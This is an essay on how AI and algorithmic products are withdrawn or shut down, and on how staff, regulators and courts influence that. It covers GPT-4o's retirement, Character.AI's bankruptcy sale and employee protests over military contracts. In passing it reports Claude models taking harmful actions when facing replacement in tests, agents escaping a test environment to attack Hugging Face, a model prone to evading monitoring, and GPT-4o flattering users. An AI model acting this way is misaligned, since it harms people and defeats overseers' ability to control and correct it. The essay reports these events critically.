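On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians backed the request. Frazier (2026) writes in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while the law's legislative history points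 to a different kind of threat.

The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse's evidence is three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive. These cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but they are weak grounds for a forecast without a count of the requests it turned down.

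The California case has moved less. The government appealed Lin's temporary order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, on 2 April. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling too, but it is unclear whether the government did.

It is also unclear whether the department removed Claude on schedule. Hegseth's six months ended on 27 August, the day Lin ruled, and the 180 days ended at the start of September. Lin's order in March had suspended Hegseth's instructions but didn't require the department to keep Claude, and the section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout. The department could therefore have continued removing Claude.

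The government's withdrawal from Claude seems to have slowed. In April the administration was reportedly still letting government staff and contractors use it, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. In the summer, government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended, and argued that this showed the company had suffered little harm. Their account is hard to reconcile with the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's statement that the department cancelled its contracts after the March notice.

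Meanwhile, parts of the government were adopting newer Anthropic models. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around April, about a month after Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

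## When a company withdraws its own product

A company that builds a system and runs it on its own servers can switch it off without waiting for a contract to expire or a vendor to respond, because it controls the code and the machines and has the right to stop. Anthropic, by contrast, could not switch off the copies of Claude that the Department of War was running. A company that can withdraw its product usually hesitates because it would lose revenue and users who have grown attached to the product, and because it still has obligations to the investors who funded the product's growth and to customers with unfinished contracts.

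### Two withdrawals over harm and one over losses

Twitter's cropping algorithm chose which part of a photograph people saw in their feeds before they clicked on it. Lee-Luda, a chatbot made by the Korean start-up ScatterLab, had the character of a 20-year-old student. Zillow Offers, run by the US property website Zillow, bought homes directly from their owners at prices Zillow's software helped to set, then resold them.

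| | Twitter's cropping algorithm | Lee-Luda | Zillow Offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Senior technology and design executives | ScatterLab's management | Zillow's board |
| Main evidence | Users' tests with pairs of faces, then an internal study | Screenshots of hateful replies, and complaints about private messages | A $304 million write-down on homes it had overpaid for |
| How long it took | Under eight months from the first complaints to the change on phones | About three weeks from launch to suspension | About two weeks from halting purchases to the decision to close, then well into 2022 to sell the homes |
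| What replaced it | Whole pictures in the feed, and a preview before posting | Nothing until a new version in October 2022 | Offers from another home-buying company, Opendoor, on Zillow's site |

Twitter's cropping algorithm predicted where people would look first in a picture and centred the preview there. In September 2020, a man whose complaint about Zoom's virtual backgrounds had gone viral noticed that Twitter's preview of his screenshots showed his white face and cut out his Black colleague's. Other users then posted their own tests. Twitter replied that it had checked for bias before launch and found none, but in October it announced that it would rely less on automatic cropping.

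Twitter's internal study of its image-cropping algorithm, published in May 2021, found an 8 percent departure from equal treatment in favour of women and a 4 percent departure in favour of white people over Black people. These effects are fairly small, and a company might well have tried to repair a more valuable system. But cropping earned Twitter nothing by itself, and the company could replace it by showing the whole picture. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, concluded that people should decide how to crop their own photographs. That August, Twitter offered prizes to anyone who found more bias in the algorithm, which was easier to do because the company had already given it up.

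ScatterLab had a lot to lose by withdrawing its chatbot Lee-Luda, which had attracted around 750,000 users after its launch in December 2020. The bot answered by picking from about 100 million sentences that young women had written to other people. ScatterLab had obtained them through an older app that analysed couples' messages. Users soon got replies that insulted lesbians, Black people and disabled people, and some customers of the older app realised that the company had used their conversations. ScatterLab suspended the bot on 11 January 2021 and said days later that it would destroy the database and the model.

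South Korea's privacy regulator fined ScatterLab in April, three months after the suspension, so no legal order had forced the company to stop, though it probably expected one. The new version generated its replies instead of copying them from real messages. This dealt with one of the two main complaints but still let the company sell much the same kind of companion.

Zillow stopped buying homes on 18 October 2021 and at first blamed a shortage of workers to renovate them. On 2 November it announced it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Rich Barton, its chief executive, said home prices had been much harder to forecast than the company had expected. In the previous quarter Zillow had bought nearly 9,700 homes and sold about 3,000.

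Bad forecasting can't fully explain why Zillow stopped buying homes, because Opendoor bought them in a similar way and kept doing so. Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, so Zillow's investors were probably lucky that it left when it did. But Zillow's shares fell by about a quarter the day after it announced its exit, and some shareholders sued.

Zillow also couldn't stop immediately, because it had agreed to buy more than 8,000 further homes and the owners were relying on those sales. It kept its pricing software, which it still uses to publish estimates of what millions of homes are worth. The closure of Zillow Offers doesn't meet Johnson and colleagues' definition of abandonment, because Zillow acted for financial reasons and ended only one use of the algorithm.

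Zillow's board saw the losses in the company's own accounts, while Twitter and ScatterLab learned of the harm from outsiders. A company that can stop a harmful product overnight may therefore take months to consider doing so. ScatterLab withdrew Lee-Luda quickly partly because it was new and few people depended on it.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, and many people depended on it. Consumers got no notice, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. When they opened an old conversation with GPT-4o, it continued with GPT-5. Business customers who had built GPT-4o into their own software could keep using it.

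The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would watch how much they used it. By 12 August all paying users had access again. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired the model. Some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions in protest, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. OpenAI was probably concerned about lost revenue, since it restored the model only to paying customers, though the cost of running an old model may also explain that restriction.

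*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from the nine days around the removal. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts are good evidence of what the protesters argued, but because they came from only 381 accounts, they are a poor guide to how many ChatGPT users agreed.

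People who used GPT-4o for work had spent months learning to get good results from it, and one said that losing it without notice was a huge blow to a creative business. GPT-5 might have been more capable, but that did little to help users who found its writing worse. Others objected that OpenAI had taken away the choice of models they had paid for. Lai argues that this loss of choice turned private disappointment into a protest about users' rights.

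Users' attachment to GPT-4o could be intense. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes crediting the model with helping the poster through anxiety and depression. Users' distress at the withdrawal was real, and OpenAI had spent more than a year selling a product that encouraged this attachment.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move creative work to GPT-5 and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It argued that newer models now let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI said retiring the model would let it focus on the models most people used.

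Fortune calculated that a tenth of a percent could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That estimate may be too low, since Willison had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million the previous August. The percentage is also a poor measure of demand among people who could choose GPT-4o, because users on the free plan didn't have that option.

OpenAI had also made GPT-4o harder to use. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. A user who wanted GPT-4o for those conversations had less reason to keep selecting it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) treats these changes as part of the dispute, along with the two removals.

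Wu collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Besides asking OpenAI to keep the model, users disputed whether the replacements were adequate and whether the company's reasons were good enough, and made demands about how it should manage its models. Like Lai's sample, this one includes only people who cared enough to use the hashtag.

Altman had promised plenty of notice, but OpenAI gave 15 days. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. Developers kept access for longer, under the separate notice periods for business customers. But on 17 February OpenAI also withdrew the developers' version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT. The newest version still available to them dated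 from November 2024, so even someone able to build a private replacement couldn't recreate the GPT-4o that people had used in 2025.

#### The case for removing it sooner

Critics of GPT-4o thought OpenAI should not have brought the model back after removing it in August 2025. In April, the company had withdrawn an update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Shortly before the August removal, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

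Later that month the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with the model. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, and their allegations included other suicides and severe delusions. In its January announcement, OpenAI mentioned none of this and cited only low usage and better replacements as reasons. OpenAI was defending the product in court and had an obvious interest in not calling it dangerous, so its stated reasons may be incomplete.

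A member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" wrote more bluntly in November 2025, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." He later deleted the post, which Wu quotes. An *aligned* model behaves as its developers and users would want.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to campaign against its retirement, and that this attachment is itself a safety problem. The warning has some merit. Companies normally learn that a product is bad when customers leave, and they lose that signal if the harm is that people can't leave. But a company could use the same reasoning to dismiss any complaint from a satisfied user, including a novelist who simply preferred GPT-4o's prose.

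OpenAI also had a reason not to remove GPT-4o suddenly. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison discusses, observed that losing the model without warning could hurt people who already relied on it for advice about their lives. Sending emotional conversations to a different model was a sensible fix, but OpenAI should have told users clearly before it began.

The timetable is hard to defend. Giving GPT-4o back to paying users for six months was a mistake if the model was dangerous enough to remove. If it wasn't, 15 days was very little notice for people who had organised their work around it, especially after Altman's promise.

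### Keeping the weights of retired models

OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back within days because it still had the model and was still running it for business customers. On 4 November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. This at least partly preserves the option of bringing a retired model back, so retirement is closer to a long suspension than to deletion.

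Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* reports that storing weights is cheap, but the cost of offering models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic therefore promised to keep old models without promising to keep them available.

Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its view of being retired and stores a report alongside the weights. Besides the effect on customers, Anthropic's reasons include the limits that retirement puts on research, the risks to AI safety and the possible welfare of the models. In its safety tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement. The company is uncertain whether its models have moral status, and presents the interviews as a precaution that requires few resources.

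Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. The Decoder reported that Anthropic still offers it, partly because it was popular, but has not committed to keeping later models available. Anthropic can reverse a retirement, but its customers have no right to get a model back.

Archiving a model's weights makes much more sense when a company retires the model over cost than when it withdraws it over harm. ScatterLab said it would destroy Lee-Luda's first model, and the people whose messages the company had used would have had good reason to object if it had archived the model instead. As long as the weights exist, a future manager can restore the model, or someone can steal it.

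Another weakness is that the commitment covers only the lifetime of the company. The blogger thezvi suggests in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic should arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it ceases to exist. Without such an arrangement, a failed company's models are property that its creditors will want to sell.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

This happened to Character.AI in October 2026. The company had settled several lawsuits accusing its chatbots of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. In September its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, left for Disney and expected some technical staff to follow, according to the company's *The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom* (2026). On 12 October it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells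 what it owns.

The board chose this course after reviewing the alternatives, and told users that the chatbots would stay on while it looked for a buyer. The company wrote in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if nobody made a suitable offer. Paid subscriptions continued, and users could still export their data or delete their accounts.

#### The auction

Once a company is bankrupt, its board must try to get the best value for creditors and others with a claim on the company. A working service with millions of accounts is usually worth more than a closed one, so bankruptcy favours keeping a product running, even when the harm it did helped cause the company's failure.

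On 4 November the court approved the rules of the sale. In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI set out deadlines for bids and objections, an auction on 1 December, and then a hearing where the judge would decide whether to approve the result. Such sales usually begin with a *stalking horse*, a bidder whose early offer sets a minimum for the others. Disney was the stalking horse for some of the assets. It offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property, and didn't want to run the chatbots.

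For the app itself, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company set up in Delaware the day before, as the opening bidder. It offered $10 million in cash, with a $350,000 fee if another bidder won (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret, arguing that disclosure could reveal an investment strategy. The judge accepted the bid on condition that the company named the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

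Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a final bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer gets the brand, the app and website, and the AI models, and plans to keep the service running. Disney has said it will hire most of the workforce, so the buyer may have to run the service without many of the people who built it.

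#### The objection over users' chats

Before the auction, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the terms of the sale. The platform held conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with location data and risk scores the company had given some users. Many people had told the bots about self-harm, eating disorders or sex, sometimes believing the conversation was private.

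The states argued that Character.AI had promised not to sell this data and that bankruptcy didn't release it from the promise. The opening agreement did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections, and it placed no limits on using or reselling the chats. The states also argued that nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards that state laws on companion chatbots require. At a minimum, they wanted the court to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information from the sale.

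Character.AI replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it was not selling user data to a data buyer, and that the information would move with the platform so that people could still open their accounts, characters and old chats. The distinction is fair, and users who want to keep talking to the same character presumably want the history too. But a buyer that plans to run the app now may want to sell the data later, and the company's assurance that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, is committed to high privacy standards is only as reliable as the terms that back it.

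The states did get a large concession on minors. Character.AI, which in 2025 had barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its bots, announced after the auction that the buyer would get none of their accounts or associated data. It didn't explain what would happen to that data.

The exclusion may also miss some of the conversations the states were worried about. They objected to the sale of chats that users had written as minors, and someone who confided in a bot at 16 may now be 19, with an adult's account. A child who gave a false age would also have an adult's account, unless the company's age checks had caught it. The sale also includes the models, and if Character.AI trained them on children's chats, leaving out the accounts won't undo that training.

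Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, wanted the court to pause the sale of both data and models until it had established how the company built the models and whether the company had any right to the data. But a bankrupt company has little money to keep a service going while experts investigate, and its assets lose value as they do, so a long pause might have closed the platform without anyone deciding to close it. Given what the chats contain, that risk seems worth taking to protect the data, but a sudden closure could also hurt users who rely on the bots, much as Fiesler feared with GPT-4o.

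As of early December, the court had not approved the sale but was due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December. The company expected to complete the deal around the end of the month. If Smirks and Pangs drops out, a second bidder, Immersive Holdings, is entitled to buy the platform. Users have no vote, but they can delete their accounts before the sale closes.

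## What technical staff can do from inside

Twitter and ScatterLab learned from outsiders that their products were doing harm, but technologists inside a company can often find such problems sooner because they see test results and logs that nobody else does. Some could also switch the system off themselves, though hardly any have the right to. Their main option is *escalation*, which means passing a concern up the organisation to someone with the authority to stop the system.

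### From a finding to a shutdown

Suppose an engineer at the vendor behind the invented city's risk score notices that the model adds about 20 points to any claim with no previous address. People who have just moved out of a shelter often leave that field blank. So a claim that should score 55 scores 75, and the software holds it for an investigator.

The engineer's report has to let someone else repeat the finding. It should include the test, a rough count of the claims affected, how confident the engineer is, and what will happen if nobody acts. The count may be hard to get, because the vendor sees the scores but not what the city does with them.

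Someone then has to *triage* the report, which means deciding how urgent it is compared with everything else the company could fix. If the product's manager does this alone, they may have to weigh fixing the fault against releasing the next version on time. Sending a copy to someone outside the team makes the report harder to ignore.

The report also needs a named decision-maker, a deadline, and a rule for what happens if the deadline passes. Chicago's mayor was able to end the city's use of ShotSpotter because the contract expired unless someone signed a renewal, but a faulty system usually keeps running until somebody decides to stop it. If the fault wrongly holds 100 claims a month, a three-week wait for a meeting means late rent support for another 70 households. Under a rule that switches the score off after two working days without a decision, the people who want to keep it would have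 to make their case.

An *interim shutdown* stops the system while staff investigate. It is easier for managers to approve than a permanent shutdown, because nobody has to admit that the product has failed. But even an engineer with the right access shouldn't do it alone here, because turning off the model could delay everyone's rent. The vendor has to call the integrator, and the integrator has to call the city, before anyone turns it off.

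Finally, someone other than the person who approved the model should lead a review to decide whether to turn the score back on. Whoever leads the review should also reopen the claims that the fault delayed. The engineer should hear the result, because people who never get an answer tend to stop reporting.

None of this helps if nobody acts on the warning signs. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that OpenAI had "ignored or missed" signs of escaped agents in the weeks before, and that it kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

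If OpenAI's staff missed the signs, the company needs better monitoring, but if they saw them and the tests continued anyway, it needs someone outside the research team who can halt a test.

### Who may order a stop

Large US banks use models to approve loans and measure risk, and they employ *validators* to test models that other staff have built. The regulators' *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) stated that control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. It also advised banks not to use a seriously flawed model, or to use it only under tight limits, until they had fixed it.

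Validators can have this authority and still give way to pressure. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's validators approved a new model for measuring the risk of a portfolio its traders ran from London. The measured risk fell by about half. Staff were copying data into the model's spreadsheets by hand, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013) found that the unit that wanted the model had pressed for quick approval, which may have made the validators more willing to overlook its flaws. The bank went back to the old model in May. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year, mostly because of the trades themselves, but the faulty model had made them look safer than they were.

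In April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance, on which banks had relied heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the agencies as saying that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG (2026) points out that regulators can still object when poor control of models is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law.

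A validator who wants to stop a model therefore depends mostly on the bank's own rules. The regulators' guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The guidance covers a statistical model used to decide who gets a mortgage, but not a chatbot that answers customers' questions about mortgages.

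AI companies' published policies usually leave the decision with executives. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of staff makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave deployment decisions jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy. The officer had more formal power than OpenAI's advisers, but the policy didn't give ordinary engineers the right to stop a deployment.

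OpenAI's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, whose powers have grown. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its task was to make recommendations to the full board, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. That September, the company announced that the committee could delay a release. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring, and Delaware's include the committee's power to halt a release. Under another condition, directors may weigh only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, in safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised the restructuring, considers this condition the most important.

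This authority is real and sits outside the product team, but it mainly covers releases, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Outsiders also can't easily tell how the committee uses it. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had deployed its Astra model after acknowledging that Astra would be harder to monitor and more prone to evading monitoring.

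### What technologists do about their concerns

Most technologists work somewhere without a committee of this kind. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 people about their ethical concerns at work. The participants came from five continents, and many worked outside the big technology companies. Their concerns ranged from single bugs to whether their industry should exist, and included military work, surveillance and advertising.

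Widder and colleagues found that engineers usually recognised problems but held back because they couldn't afford to lose their jobs or because their organisation rewarded people for shipping the product. Even fairly senior engineers often couldn't get a concern resolved. The paper concludes that ethics training and checklists are not enough, and that engineers need more power, especially collective power. The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second, because the study describes well why individuals fail but didn't compare them with groups.

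*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners and found that women, people of colour and disabled people reported ethical concerns more often than their colleagues. If that pattern holds generally, a company whose engineers are mostly men from similar backgrounds will hear about fewer problems, however good its reporting system is. Practitioners of all kinds in the survey often lacked the support to address the problems they noticed.

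Teams also limit what counts as reasonable to say. *Power and Play* (2024) reports on three corporate teams and one group of activists who played a game that prompted them to discuss AI ethics, then described how it compared with their usual conversations. People's willingness to criticise depended on rank and on ideas about what was "in scope". The game was unlikely to change a product, but it could help people find colleagues who shared their doubts. Four groups are too few to show how common these limits are.

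Supply chains are another obstacle because engineers often feel responsible only for the components they control. The vendor's engineer in the invented city might well fix the blank-address fault and never ask what happened to the people whose claims it had put on hold.

### Project Maven

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Staff were already arguing about it internally when Gizmodo revealed Google's role in March 2018. About 4,000 employees, roughly one in 20, eventually signed a letter asking Google to cancel the work and promise never to build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned.

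On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

Press coverage alone probably wouldn't have made Google leave the project. Google had a commercial reason to stay, since internal emails reported by Gizmodo suggested that the project could grow from $15 million to as much as $250 million a year. But the company also depended on engineers whom its rivals were eager to hire. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers had refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive government work, and that the company postponed it. An engineer who refuses to build something has much more power than one who objects to a finished system, because the company can keep running the finished system without their help.

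Google's staff changed what the company did but had little effect on Project Maven. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. In February 2025, Google dropped the pledge on weapons from its principles.

### The campaign at Microsoft

The Microsoft campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, began in 2024 with a petition asking the company to end its contracts with the Israeli military and government. That October, Microsoft fired two organisers, Abdo Mohamed and Hossam Nasr, after they held a vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza.

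The protests then became more disruptive. In April 2025 an engineer, Ibtihal Aboussad, interrupted a speech at Microsoft's 50th anniversary event, and the company fired her. Another engineer lost his job in May after interrupting chief executive Satya Nadella. In August, protesters camped at the headquarters and a smaller group occupied company president Brad Smith's office. Microsoft fired four more employees within days. It cited serious breaches of its policies and said staff had proper channels for raising concerns.

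| | Google, 2018 | Microsoft, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What staff wanted | An end to Maven and a promise not to build warfare technology | An end to contracts with the Israeli military and government |
| Signatures | About 4,000, or one employee in 20 | More than 1,500, or under 1 percent of employees |
| Cost to staff | About a dozen resignations | At least eight dismissals |
| Other pressure | Press coverage, outside academics | Two press investigations, human rights groups, shareholders |
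| What the company did | Let the contract lapse in 2019 | Disabled some services in September 2025 |
| What continued | The Pentagon's project, with other companies | Most of Microsoft's work for the ministry |

More than a year of petitions and protests by Microsoft staff did not get any service switched off. Microsoft disabled some of Unit 8200's cloud services seven weeks after the Guardian's August 2025 story, and it thanked the newspaper but not its own employees. The Guardian's new evidence was clearly a more immediate cause than the protests.

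But staff helped in less obvious ways. Microsoft cited concerns from employees and the public as a reason for its first review. The Guardian relied on leaked company documents and on sources who included Microsoft employees, so some staff achieved more by talking to reporters than they could have by interrupting speeches. The protests also made it harder for executives to ignore the August story, though it's impossible to say whether they would have acted as quickly without the campaign.

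Google's protesters did better than Microsoft's partly because they had a single contract to oppose and far more support. They may also have had better timing. Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs in 2025, and threats to quit worry a company less when it is already cutting staff.

Both campaigns depended on staff knowing what their employer was selling and to whom. In 2026, workers called on Google, Microsoft and Amazon to disclose their contracts with immigration agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. Disclosure is a smaller demand than cancelling a contract, but staff can't escalate concerns about work they don't know about.

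### Staff and the Pentagon in 2026

When the Department of War demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, employees of rival companies took Anthropic's side. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on an open letter on 27 February. By 10 March, nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a letter urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands.

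More than 30 of them, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed an *amicus brief*, a document in which outsiders to a case give the court information or arguments. They signed as individuals, not for their companies. They argued that Anthropic's limits addressed real technical concerns, because current AI "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", according to *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) by Protect Democracy, whose lawyers filed the brief. The docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse shows that the employees filed it with the D.C. Circuit in March and again in April, but the court ruled against Anthropic.

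The brief carried some weight as expert opinion. Its signers build competing products and might have gained from Anthropic's exclusion, so nobody could easily accuse them of protecting their own sales. But the brief had no visible effect on their employers. OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal and said the issues "deserved more deliberation than they got".

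On 1 May the department named Google among eight companies with agreements on using AI in classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a researcher at the company, describes trying to prevent this by lobbying Dean over lunch, messaging the chief executive and proposing a framework that the company never evaluated. Senior managers had insisted that Google wouldn't give in. By Turner's account, his concern reached people with the authority to act on it and they decided against him, so a better reporting channel wouldn't have changed the outcome.

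*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned in October over the company's existing military contracts. Liguori had been working on ways to cut the power grid's energy use. Someone in that job has no military work to refuse, and so has much less to withhold than the nine engineers of 2018.

*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Liguori also objected to Project Nimbus. Even if managers had agreed, they could not have cut Israel off without breaking the Nimbus contract.

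Staff find it much easier to organise when their leaders agree with them. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter about slowing automated AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive also signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the letter as companies. The signatories asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. Notebookcheck points out that they didn't ask anyone to switch anything off.

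### Staff who want the military work

Petitions overrepresent staff who object to a contract, since those who are content with it have no reason to start a petition. Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed 160 AI professionals in the US for *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020). Most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, and more were willing when the purpose was humanitarian. The survey was small, and opinion may have shifted since the war in Gaza and the dispute with Anthropic.

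During the argument over Maven, Google held a discussion three times in one day so that staff in different time zones could watch. The New York Times reported that the speakers included Meredith Whittaker, who opposed the contract, as well as Greene and Vint Cerf, a Google vice-president who had helped pioneer the internet at the Defense Department. Supporters of such work argue that better image analysis can help soldiers avoid killing civilians, and that if careful engineers refuse, the military will hire less careful ones. They also object to a small group of well-paid employees overruling an elected government.

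The argument about replacement fits what happened to Maven, but it is a weaker reason for any particular engineer to take part, since it would justify almost any work that someone else is willing to do. The democratic objection is a good argument against sabotage or secretly disabling a system the military relies on. It is a weak argument against a petition or a resignation, because the government can still find another supplier.

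### Legal protection for staff who report risks

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, but they don't require anyone to stop the system while the authorities investigate.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly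 updates to the person who used it.

This act wouldn't help the vendor's engineer in the invented city, because a risk score for rent support is not a frontier model and late rent does not count as a catastrophe. California's general whistleblower law would help if the engineer worked there and reasonably believed that the score broke the law, for example by discriminating against disabled people. It wouldn't help an engineer who thought the score was cruel but believed it was legal.

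In 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies argued in a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (reproduced by VentureBeat), that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline is useful only if whoever answers it can get a decision from someone with authority.

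Another gap is that California protects people who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to the press or a private organisation, according to Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Bullock as adding that disclosures to outside AI safety groups probably shouldn't be protected. That view has some merit, because a company can't let each employee decide which of its secrets to share and with whom. But outside groups often have more technical expertise than the officials meant to receive the reports.

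The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive is broader. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and organisations with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel and normally respond within three months. Whistleblowers can go public and keep their protection if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. Since August 2026 the directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act.

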